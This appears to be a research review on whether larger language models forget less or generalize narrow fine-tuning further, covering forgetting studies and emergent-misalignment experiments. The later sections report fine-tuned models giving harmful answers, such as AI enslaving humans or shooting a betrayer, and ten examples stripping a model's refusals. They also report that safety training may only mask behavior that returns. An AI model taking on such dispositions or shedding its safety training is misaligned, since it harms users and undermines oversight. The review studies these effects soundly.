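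They tested both versions with residual networks trained from scratch on Split-CIFAR10, which divides the CIFAR-10 classes into a sequence of tasks. Width reduced forgetting only in the version that became lazier as it widened, so width itself was not the cause. A simpler network trained on scrambled digits gave the same result and matched a theoretical calculation for infinite width.

This explains why the earlier studies conflict. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained briefly with a standard parameterization, so their wider networks stayed close to lazy training. Wenger and colleagues trained for longer, which gave the features time to change. Graldi and colleagues reran that experiment and confirmed that longer training and fairly high learning rates changed the kernel more.

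On Split-CIFAR10, forgetting stayed low when γ₀ was below about 0.1 and rose sharply above that. Wider networks forgot less, but only below this value. The features also changed little at low γ₀ and much more at high γ₀.

The sharp rise may be partly due to the learning rate, which in this setup grows with the square of γ₀. Raising γ₀ from 0.1 to 1 therefore makes the learning rate 100 times larger, and Graldi and colleagues point out that this may be higher than is best for rich training. If the learning rate scaled differently with γ₀, the jump near 0.1 might be smaller or occur at a higher γ₀.

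Lazy training also makes networks learn new tasks less well, because their features barely change. On Split-CIFAR10, accuracy across all the tasks was highest when γ₀ was about 0.1, at every width. But when the networks trained on all the classes together, richer training and greater width always helped.

The best γ₀ also depends on how similar the tasks are. Graldi and colleagues varied similarity by scrambling larger or smaller parts of the digit images. When the tasks were more alike, the features changed less at every γ₀, forgetting rose sharply at a higher γ₀, and richer training gave the best results.

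They then divided TinyImageNet, a set of everyday images, into tasks with different numbers of classes. Tasks with more classes are more varied and therefore have more in common with each other. When each task had 40 classes, making training richer beyond a certain point reduced forgetting. The network's features changed during the first task but hardly changed during later ones. Graldi and colleagues call this the pretraining effect, because the first task supplied features that later tasks could reuse. Greater width consistently reduced forgetting in this setting.

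This could explain why size helped only pretrained models in Ramasesh and colleagues' experiments. Pretraining is rich and supplies features, so fine-tuning can be nearly lazy. The house-number task is harder to explain this way, because larger models forgot less there even though the task required large changes inside the network.

### A theory of lazy forgetting

Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026), in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks*, first released in 2025, derive how forgetting depends on width, the amount of data and the length of training. They study a network with one hidden layer in the kernel regime, where training is lazy. Each task is to separate two classes that each form two opposite clusters, so no straight boundary can divide them. The clusters for different tasks are perpendicular to each other. With high probability, and ignoring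 constants and logarithmic factors, the rise in an old task's training loss is at most

ηT√K / (d√n) + ηT√K / d² + η²T²K² / √m

Here T is the number of steps per task, K the number of tasks, d the dimension of the data, n the number of examples per task, and m the number of hidden units.

Only the last term shrinks as the network gets wider, so width alone cannot guarantee zero forgetting. That term grows with the square of the training length, so doubling the training length requires a network 16 times as wide to keep the term the same. This agrees with the finding that long training can remove the benefit of width. But the formula is an upper bound and holds only for lazy training, so it does not predict how much a network will forget once its features start to change.

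In Taheri and colleagues' theory and experiments, more data in later tasks reduced forgetting of earlier tasks. They increased the number of examples without increasing the number of training steps, which makes the gradients less noisy. This doesn't necessarily contradict the scaling law from Bethune and colleagues, in which more new text causes more forgetting, because the language models in those experiments also trained for longer when they had more new text.

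The theoretical guarantee requires enormous networks, with the number of hidden units growing as the eighth power of the data's dimension, but the general trends appeared in much smaller ones. Increasing the number of hidden units from 100 to 1,000 reduced forgetting, but increasing it to 10,000 made almost no further difference. *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a more general argument, without specifying the training algorithm.

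### Whether language models fine-tune lazily

Fine-tuning starts from useful features and often moves the weights only slightly, so it could be lazy even in a model whose pretraining was rich. Small weight changes do not prove this, because they can still change the kernel. To check, researchers compare the kernel or the features before and after fine-tuning, or compare the fine-tuned model with a linear approximation of it.

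Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, made the last comparison. They used LoRA to fine-tune the 125-million-parameter RoBERTa-base to judge whether sentences were grammatical and whether film reviews were positive. A linear approximation keeps the gradients fixed at their pretrained values:

f_linear(x) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

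where θ₀ holds the pretrained parameters and θ the trained ones. The researchers also added a penalty for moving away from θ₀, which should make this approximation more accurate.

On the grammar task, a fairly strong penalty cut the distance moved from 0.96 to 0.35 and the gap between the real and linear models' outputs from 1.47 to 1.12, while accuracy stayed at about 80%. On film reviews, the same penalty reduced the gap from 2.79 to 2.30, and accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 91.2%. Weaker penalties increased the film-review gap, to as much as 3.40. Fine-tuning can therefore stay closer to lazy training with little loss of accuracy on these simple tasks, but it does not do so automatically. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that earlier work on the kernel view of fine-tuning also found cases where the linear approximation failed.

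*Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) studies a larger model, comparing the kernel of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 before and after fine-tuning on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. On a scale where 1 means the pattern of similarities is unchanged, the median score across four depths and five positions in the text was 0.980, and every score was above 0.95. The researchers consider this close enough to use a linear theory for predictions, but not proof of exact laziness, because the kernel changed early in training by an amount that depended on the task.

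The training method also affects how far a model's features move. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, with reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' features considerably more. In Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, the kernel changed only marginally during reinforcement learning, and the paper concludes that this kind of training is lazy. This fits the robot experiments in which on-policy reinforcement learning caused almost no forgetting, though those experiments did not measure the kernel.

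Fine-tuning therefore seems to range from nearly lazy to moderately rich. Brief training on a familiar task, or reinforcement learning, may hardly change a model's features. Supervised training changes them more, and long training at a high learning rate probably does too. The two kernel measurements in larger models come from different tasks and training methods, so they cannot show whether size makes language models lazier.

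The results on width do not settle this either. Larger language models usually have more layers as well as wider ones, and depth increased forgetting in Mirzadeh and colleagues' experiments. Developers may also choose a different learning rate for each size. In the LoRA experiment on Qwen 2.5, the shared settings may have changed the larger models' features more than the smaller models'. Researchers could test this by measuring the features at each size.

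If fine-tuning is lazy, it builds new behavior from features the pretrained model already has. Those features include the gradients of all its trainable weights, so lazy training can teach more than a new output layer on a frozen network could. Wenger and colleagues give the standard result for lazy training in a form that shows how the change reaches other inputs:

f_after(x) ≈ f_before(x) + Σⱼ vⱼ K(x, xⱼ)

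The sum runs over the training examples xⱼ, and training determines the weights vⱼ. The change on any other input depends on its similarity to those examples under the kernel K, which comes from the pretrained model. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on bad medical advice. If the pretrained model's gradients for bad medical advice resemble those for bad financial advice, lazy training will make both more likely. If the gradients are perpendicular, the likelihood of bad financial advice will stay the same. In either case, the model could keep its scores in arithmetic or translation.

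## Training strength, and whether old abilities are erased or masked

The learning rate strongly affects how much fine-tuning changes a model. Using one rate for every model size in a study assumes that its effect is equally strong on all of them. If the rate changes a large model more than a small one, the large model will forget more, and the difference will look like an effect of size.

### One learning rate for several sizes

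O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested whether the best learning rate changes with model size. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 and Llama models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters on data from four companies. With LoRA, a rate of about 0.001 gave nearly the lowest loss on the new data at every size. With full fine-tuning, the best rate was about 0.00003 and showed no clear trend with size. It is therefore reasonable to use the same moderate rate for every size. At 0.003, however, the larger models became unstable first, so a shared rate that is too high puts them at a disadvantage.

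This experiment measured only how well the models learned, and a learning rate that is best for learning can be bad for retention. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion parameters at a range of learning rates. Among runs that reached the same loss on the new data, those with higher learning rates scored lower on six general tests, and their internal features had rotated further from the original model's.

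Their explanation is that longer steps are less efficient. If the loss has slope g and curvature λ in the direction of a step, a step of length s lowers it by about

gs − ½λs²

while the features rotate roughly in proportion to s. With g and λ both equal to 1, a step of length 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.18 and a step of length 1 lowers it by 0.5. The longer step rotates the features five times as far for less than three times the improvement.

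Training takes longer at low learning rates. When Marek and colleagues trained 6-million-parameter models to the same loss on Spanish, lower rates caused less forgetting of English, but once the rate was low, halving it again doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting. A low rate may also limit learning. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that a fixed small rate severely hurt performance on the new task.

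Comparing training methods at a shared learning rate can be misleading. In *Forget About It* (2025), a method for reducing forgetting beat ordinary sequential fine-tuning by 10.3 points when both used the same rate. When each used its best rate, the gap was 1.1 points, which is within the noise. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that the choice of rates also affects comparisons between LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA learns less and forgets less when each method uses only the rate at which it learns best, but across many rates, some full fine-tuning run learns more and forgets less than LoRA.

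### Forgetting and the KL divergence

The learning rate is only one influence on how far training moves a model. *RL's Razor* looked for a measure of this movement that would predict forgetting regardless of settings or training method. The researchers first trained a small network on pictures of clothing and of handwritten digits. For a digit, any label of the same parity counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as "2". They then trained the network on digits alone, in several different ways, and measured how much worse it became at clothing.

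The table shows how well each kind of change predicted forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve accounts for.

| What changed | R² |
|---|---|
| Outputs, by KL divergence from the original model to the new one | 0.96 |
| Outputs, by KL divergence in the opposite direction | 0.93 |
| Outputs, by total variation (half the summed differences in probability) | 0.80 |
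| Internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

The prediction needs no old data because the KL divergence is measured on the new task. Runs with different training methods fell on the same curve.

Reinforcement learning changed models' outputs less than supervised fine-tuning did. In the language-model experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model learned mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools. As it improved at the new task, its scores on general tests fell with supervised fine-tuning but hardly changed with reinforcement learning.

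The digit task shows why. Suppose that, for a 4, the network gives 40% probability to "4", 30% to "2", 10% to "0" and 20% to odd digits. Reinforcement learning samples the network's own answers and reinforces the correct ones. In the ideal case this removes the odd digits and keeps the even ones in proportion, giving 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. The KL divergence from the new outputs to the old is −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats. Supervised training that labels every even digit "0" also makes every answer correct, but it moves the outputs by −ln 0.1, or 2.3 nats. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards finds the correct solution closest to the original model. The proof uses the direction of KL divergence that came second in the table.

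Reinforcement learning can penalize wrong answers, unlike supervised fine-tuning, but this does not seem to explain why it preserves old abilities better. A version that used only the model's correct answers retained old abilities about as well as the full method, while a method that penalized wrong answers written by another model did no better than supervised fine-tuning. In a second experiment, supervised training on the correct digit labels closest to the original network's outputs caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so forgetting depended on the answers the network learned to give.

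The relationship was weaker in language models (R² of 0.71), which the researchers attribute to noisy measurements. They say that they cannot explain why a larger KL divergence on the new task damages old abilities, and that the result may not hold in the largest models. They also did not test reinforcement learning methods that reuse answers from earlier versions of the model.

### Gentler supervised fine-tuning

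Joshi and colleagues argue that supervised fine-tuning forgets much less than such comparisons suggest. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on chemistry questions, tool use or US bar exam questions, with seven learning rates and three batch sizes. They then tested nine kinds of older ability and behavior, including coding, mathematics and refusing harmful requests.

Higher learning rates improved results on the new task only up to a point, while forgetting kept growing. Each task had a learning rate above which the average loss on the old tests passed 12 points, the study's threshold for catastrophic forgetting. That rate varied by task, and in some cases it fell within the range that gave nearly the best results on the new task. A researcher who looked only at the new task could easily choose a model that had lost much of its earlier ability. On tool use, for example, a learning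 rate of 0.00005 with a batch size of 64 gave 67.4% on the new task and 54.3% on six of the old tests. A learning rate of 0.00001 with a batch size of 16 gave 66.3% on the new task and 63.5% on the same old tests.

Joshi and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which the model writes its own answers and learns from a copy of itself that has seen a worked example. Self-distillation worked well across a wider range of settings. With well-chosen settings, the two methods performed similarly on chemistry and tool use, but on the bar exam self-distillation gained more (26.7 points against 23.3) and lost less (5.4 against 9.9). On-policy training therefore helps but is not always necessary. This is compatible with the KL result, since gentle supervised training may also keep the outputs close to the original. The study did not report KL divergences,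 so it does not test this explanation.

Repeating the experiment on the 14-billion-parameter version again produced runs with similar gains but very different amounts of forgetting. The table shows supervised runs chosen for the best combined result on new and old tasks.

| New task | 7B: new-task score | 7B: old points lost | 14B: new-task score | 14B: old points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 33.9% to 68.6% | 1.4 | 43.0% to 69.5% | 1.3 |
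| Tool use | 41.2% to 69.8% | 2.8 | 61.9% to 69.4% | 1.6 |
| Bar exam | 49.7% to 73.0% | 9.9 | 56.6% to 76.5% | 5.3 |

The larger model lost fewer points on all three tasks, but it also had less to learn, especially on tool use, so this is weak evidence that size helped.

The chemistry result is hard to reconcile with the size test in *RL's Razor*, where models of 3 billion to 14 billion parameters all lost substantial general ability once they did well on chemistry. Joshi and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model improved by 26 points on chemistry, but its average on the six kinds of old test most like those in *RL's Razor* only went from 67.7% to 67.6%, as a gain in coding offset losses elsewhere. Its learning rate and batch size were both among those tried for *RL's Razor*, so a narrower search does not explain the disagreement. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the amount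 of forgetting reported in a later study by some of the same researchers, and do not know why.

Their experiments on Llama models show most clearly how training strength can change the way model sizes compare. They compared gentler training settings with strong ones based on another group's script. The percentages in brackets are shares of the starting score on the old tests.

| New task and settings | 1B: points gained | 1B: old points lost | 8B: points gained | 8B: old points lost |
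|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, strong | 4.3 | 24.0 (55%) | 9.3 | 33.0 (59%) |
| General knowledge, gentle | 6.2 | 2.7 (6%) | 12.1 | none (gained 0.6) |
| Following instructions, strong | 26.3 | 20.8 (45%) | 22.6 | 25.9 (44%) |
| Following instructions, gentle | 24.6 | 3.9 (8%) | 18.2 | 1.6 (3%) |

With strong training, the larger model lost more points than the smaller one but about the same share of its old score. With gentle training, it lost less by either measure. Joshi and colleagues were not studying size, and the two models come from different Llama releases and were trained at different learning rates. Still, the same pair could support opposite conclusions about size, depending on how strongly the models were trained. This makes it more plausible that larger Qwen models forgot more in the LoRA experiment because models of all sizes were trained with the same settings.

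The losses were also uneven across tests. At the highest learning rate, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 20 to 49 points on tests where it had to write an answer, but only 3 to 8 on multiple-choice tests. In the tool-use run with the higher rate, its instruction-following score fell from 73.3% to 40.1%, while its MMLU score fell only from 71.8% to 70.5%. The model kept most of the knowledge that MMLU tests, even though it became much worse at following instructions.

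### Abilities that come back

In 2023, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that a language model first infers which task a prompt is asking for, and that fine-tuning shifts this inference toward the new task. In simplified form,

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(task | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, task)

where the sum runs over possible tasks. Suppose a model treats a prompt as a translation request 90% of the time and translates correctly in 95% of those cases. It will succeed about 86% of the time. If fine-tuning on summaries cuts the 90% to 10%, success falls to about 10%, although the model translates as well as ever when it tries. A prompt that makes the task clearer could then bring the ability back, and Kotha and colleagues did recover lost abilities by changing the prompt.

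Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, tested whether the facts themselves survive. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To see what the model still knew, Zheng and colleagues retrained copies of it on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies taken in the first 150 steps, and to 96% for those taken at the end. The retraining did not include the facts in the test, so the model must still have stored them. They call this apparent loss spurious forgetting.

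*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (October 2026) found that old facts can even return without retraining on them. The researchers trained a small model on two groups of invented people, A and B, with separate lists of hometowns, employers and other details for each group. They then trained it only on new people whose details came from group B's lists. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as this training continued, and then slowly declined. When the new people's details came from both groups' lists, recall only declined slowly.

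Their explanation is that questions about different people have much in common. If α is the shared part of the model's internal representation of each question, training on the new facts moves the representation h of every old fact at a rate of roughly

dh/dt ≈ −α × (average error gradient on the new facts)

Because this shift is the same for all the old facts, they remain distinct, but the model now favors answers from group B's lists. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift starts to interfere, and training partly reverses it. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep building up and cause the later decline. Subtracting the common shift from the outputs eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline.

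The speed of recovery depended on how quickly the model learned the new facts. Different learning rates and batch sizes changed the number of steps before recovery began by up to a factor of three, but recovery began at nearly the same accuracy on the new facts. Higher learning rates also deepened the collapse, so some of the extra forgetting they cause may be temporary.

The same pattern appeared in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model, when it learned about invented people. But when it learned which companies made certain real products, the old facts did not come back on their own. In both cases, removing the largest component of each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random component of the same size did nothing. The repair also made the model worse at recalling the new facts. This was the only pretrained model the researchers tested, and they expect unaided recovery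 to be weaker with ordinary training data.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how long a hidden ability lasts. They trained models on an artificial grammar and then on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules, but kept the ability to interpret them in a prompt for orders of magnitude more training.

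The two changes depend differently on the learning rate η. A steady push in one direction moves a weight about ηt in t steps, while random pushes move it only about η√t. Reaching a given distance therefore takes time proportional to

1/η for a steady push, and 1/η² for random ones

Across a tenfold range of learning rates η, the time for the models to stop using the old rules was proportional to 1/η, and the time for them to lose the ability to interpret those rules was proportional to 1/η². Cutting the rate to a tenth therefore makes suppression take 10 times as long and erasure 100 times as long. At a low rate, an old ability can remain for much longer after the models stop using it.

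A model trained on English and French and then on English alone behaved similarly. It stopped producing French well before step 100, but relearned it almost immediately if French returned to the training data by step 100. If French returned later, relearning was much slower. In a brief test on 0.5-billion- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding models, the researchers saw the same separation only in some cases.

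None of these studies compares how well models of different sizes recover, and there seems to be no published comparison for language models. The closest evidence is from the robot experiments, where a large pretrained model relearned an old task much faster than a small policy did, but those models also differed in pretraining and design. Two models with the same drop in accuracy could differ greatly in how much of the old ability they have lost. Researchers could test whether size matters by fine-tuning models of several sizes to the same performance on a new task and comparing how many examples of the old task each needs to recover.

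### Masked dispositions

If abilities can survive without showing in a model's behavior, the basis of an old disposition may survive too, and a new disposition may only mask it. Zheng and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B Chat, which at first refused every request in a test of harmful prompts. After training on ten examples that presented it as an absolutely obedient assistant, it refused none. Training on ten refusals then brought the refusal rate back to about 99%.

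This quick return of refusals suggests that the obedient behavior had masked the model's earlier safety training without erasing it. But ten examples might also be enough to teach refusal from scratch, and the test contained only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. A better test would also train a model without safety training on the same ten refusals, and check whether both models still answer harmless questions.

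Luo, Lee and colleagues point out that safety training can also mask an unwanted behavior and leave the representations behind it intact. A model that passes a safety test after fine-tuning may therefore return to its old behavior after a little more training or with a different kind of prompt.

In these cases the model keeps the ability to behave in the old way, but its default behavior changes. The bilingual model, for example, could still process French for some time after it had stopped writing it.

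## Whether narrow training spreads further in larger models

The most direct evidence on whether the effects of narrow training spread comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which such training makes a model broadly harmful. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in February 2025, and in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026) they argue that it is stronger in larger models. Some later comparisons support this, but others show either no effect of size or a weak trend toward less misalignment in larger models.

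### Insecure code and broad harm

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws and did not warn the user about them. According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time, which the original model rarely did, and gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for its philosophical thoughts, for example, the fine-tuned model sometimes suggested that AI should enslave humans.

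As a control, the researchers trained another copy on the same requests with secure code as the answers. The Decoder reported in *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* that this copy showed no misalignment, so training on code was not enough to cause the effect. The effect also did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code on purpose, such as for a computer security class. The number of examples also mattered, since models trained on only 500 different ones showed little misalignment.

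The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. A journal referee pointed out that the other models tested at that stage scored about 3% or less on those questions.

Betley and colleagues argue in the supplement to their paper that narrow training spreads further in larger models. After training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 was more misaligned than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini showed almost no effect, and GPT-3.5 showed very little. They suggest that the effect requires a model to infer a malicious intention behind the code and apply it elsewhere, which would be surprising in a weak model.

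These comparisons involve capability as much as size. OpenAI has not published parameter counts for any of these models. GPT-4.1 is newer and more capable than GPT-4o, but it may not be larger.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four large models. They asked the same eight questions 30 times each, and GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment from 0 (worst) to 100 (best).

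| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 30.0 |

All four models became much less aligned, but none lost detectable accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test. Training on secure code also lowered Qwen3's alignment score by 11 points, so comparing a model only with its original version can exaggerate the effect of insecure code. The table also does not isolate the effect of model size, because the OpenAI models were fully fine-tuned and the Qwen models were trained with LoRA.

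### Thirteen models trained on the same kind of code

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, made a more systematic comparison of GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. They trained the open models on 5,400 examples over about 40 steps, using LoRA adapters of the same rank, and repeated the training with a second random seed.

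The test had 240 unfinished sentences on subjects such as deception, power and violence. Each model completed every sentence three times, and another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the completions from 0 to 10. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down and shooting them.

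The researchers measured emergent misalignment as a gap:

gap = average score after secure code − average score after insecure code

A positive gap means that insecure code harmed the model's disposition more than secure code did. The table lists the models by size, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

| Model | Parameters | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
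| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| GPT-4o | about 200B (estimate) | 2.38* | not given |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | −1.46 | −0.48 |
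| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 0.07 | not given |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, had significant positive gaps with both seeds, and both have over 200 billion parameters. Three others had a significant positive gap with only one seed, and all three appear to be base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further to act as assistants.

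Across the 13 models, the correlation between size and the average gap was 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Schreiber and Goldstein also trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice. This time all 12 became significantly misaligned, and the correlation with size was 0.90.

### How well the trend holds up

Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the largest models drive the correlation for insecure code. The averages in the table give a correlation of about 0.8 across all 13 models, somewhat higher than the published figure. Among the nine models with 120 billion parameters or fewer, the correlation is only about 0.3, which could easily be due to chance. The data therefore support a difference between very large models and the rest, but not a steady increase with size.

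The model sizes are also debatable. The size given for GPT-4o is an outside estimate. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, but the analysis counts all of them. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about 37 billion per token and Qwen3-235B about 22 billion. By this count, both are smaller than the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, which use every parameter for every token, and the apparent threshold at 200 billion disappears.

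The measurements vary a good deal between experiments. Schreiber and Goldstein give GPT-4o's gap as 2.38 points in their size analysis, but their summary of its test results implies 1.34. On the eight original questions, they found a gap of about 12 points out of 100 for GPT-4o, where Costa and Vicente found 28. That difference between the studies is larger than the differences among GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 within Costa and Vicente's study. A difference between a small model in one study and a large model in another may therefore not be due to size.

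Higher starting alignment scores are unlikely to explain why the largest models had the largest gaps between their insecure and secure copies. The size correlation uses that gap, and the starting score hardly predicted it (a correlation of −0.15, well within chance). Models with higher starting scores did lose more alignment during insecure-code training (−0.60), perhaps because of something like the floor effect, since a model that already gives many harmful answers has less alignment to lose.

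Possible differences in training strength are a more serious problem. The researchers chose a separate learning rate for each model using standard rules of thumb, so the rate may have varied with size. When they cut GPT-4o's rate to 3% of the default, its gap fell from 2.38 points to 0.56, but it kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. As in the forgetting studies, the effect of training the largest models relatively strongly could therefore be mistaken for an effect of size.

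The threshold also depends on what the test measures. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, training on insecure code did significantly more damage than training on secure code in 13 runs, compared with 7 on the sentence-completion test. The affected models included both 8-billion-parameter Llamas and GPT-OSS-20B. Narrow training therefore affected the truthfulness of some small models that looked unaffected on the broader sentence-completion test.

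The medical results also rule out a general threshold at 200 billion parameters, since even the 4-billion-parameter model became misaligned. But they are harder to interpret as evidence of spread, because the test covers safety and harm to people, which is close to the behavior trained by reckless medical advice. Part of the 0.90 correlation may exist because larger models learned that behavior more thoroughly, not because it spread further. The correlation between size and lost truthfulness, which is further from the training data, was 0.72.

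### Stopping before the behavior spreads

In most of the affected runs, the model had nearly finished learning to write insecure code before it became misaligned on other subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and measured its progress on the coding task:

progress = (initial code security − current code security) / (initial code security − final code security)

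They then looked for the last copy whose alignment did not differ significantly from that of the model trained on secure code. The table shows how far training had gone by then.

| Model and seed | Last safe step (of 40) | Share of the coding task learned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, first | 24 | 97% |
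| Qwen3-235B, second | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second | 28 | 87% |

In five of the seven runs, stopping training early would have avoided significant misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the new skill (93% on average). The effects of narrow training can therefore be contained in very large models, at least for this task and early in training.

The trend with size may also partly reflect how long each model kept training after it had learned the task. The table compares every model after 40 steps, but DeepSeek-V3.1 learned almost the whole task in the first 8, and a model that learns more slowly has fewer steps left after learning it. It would be fairer to compare models when they have learned the task equally well, as the forgetting frontier does for old abilities.

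A copy counts as safe here if the test found no significant difference, but a test of 720 completions could miss a small shift. Schreiber and Goldstein also gave the early-stopped models system prompts designed to bring out bad behavior. Under a prompt telling it to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, fairly close to the copy trained on secure code (36%) and far below the fully trained one (74%).

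Under three such prompts, the early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, compared with 52% to 53% for the fully trained copy and 21% to 27% for the secure copy. Early stopping seems to have prevented most of the change in DeepSeek, but in Qwen it mainly kept the change from showing on ordinary prompts. The Qwen result resembles the masked abilities and dispositions in studies of forgetting.

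Early stopping worked less well with medical advice. On average, misalignment appeared when the models had made only 39% of their eventual progress, as measured by training loss, and no model could reach 90% without becoming misaligned. Truthfulness lasted longer. Of the six models that lost truthfulness and had a safe earlier checkpoint, four could have stayed truthful while keeping at least 90% of their progress.

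Other experiments cast some doubt on the idea that misalignment comes simply from training too long. Betley and colleagues found that a model's preference for misaligned answers leveled off when they trained it on the insecure code more than once. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports trying several learning schedules on one narrow dataset, but no run that learned the task equally well stayed better aligned. Early stopping may work when a model can learn the task without a broader change, as with insecure code in DeepSeek, but this is not always possible.

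### Small models and other kinds of harmful advice

Insecure code may be an unusually hard dataset for small models to generalize from. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained nine Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for dangerous sports. All nine, including the smallest, became misaligned on other subjects.

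A 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave misaligned answers to up to 9% of open-ended questions, while a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did so for 18% to 39%, depending on the dataset. A 32-billion-parameter coding version of Qwen had reached only 6% after training on insecure code. Changing the dataset can therefore matter as much as a 32-fold difference in size. Betley and colleagues note in the published peer-review file for their own paper that misalignment rose with size in these experiments, except in the Gemma family. Turner and colleagues describe the trend as weak.

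This result fits the argument about inferring intentions. A model can learn from the flaws in a piece of code only if it can recognize them as flaws, which small models may often fail to do. Dangerous medical advice is probably easier to recognize. On this account, larger models generalize further from insecure code mainly because they understand the examples better, and the gap between larger and smaller models should shrink when the harm is obvious. Researchers could test this by checking, before training, which models can identify the security flaws.

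Comparing two sizes from one model family removes some of the differences in design and pretraining. In *Thought Crime*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models on subtly harmful medical advice. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the 32-billion-parameter model then gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter model 0% to 9% of the time. Betley and colleagues give 18% for the larger model, perhaps because they used results from a different set of questions. After training on insecure code, however, the larger model showed no emergent misalignment.

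*The Devil in the Details* (Dickson, 2025) found the opposite trend among models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Larger models were less misaligned, with a correlation of magnitude 0.63. The result was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the reported figures imply a sample of only about nine models. Schreiber and Goldstein estimate about a 50% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. They consider the result compatible with their own because misalignment was uniformly low in this range, and they expect it to appear mainly above 200 billion parameters. But Turner and colleagues found high rates of misalignment well within this range, so any such threshold would have to apply only to certain training data.

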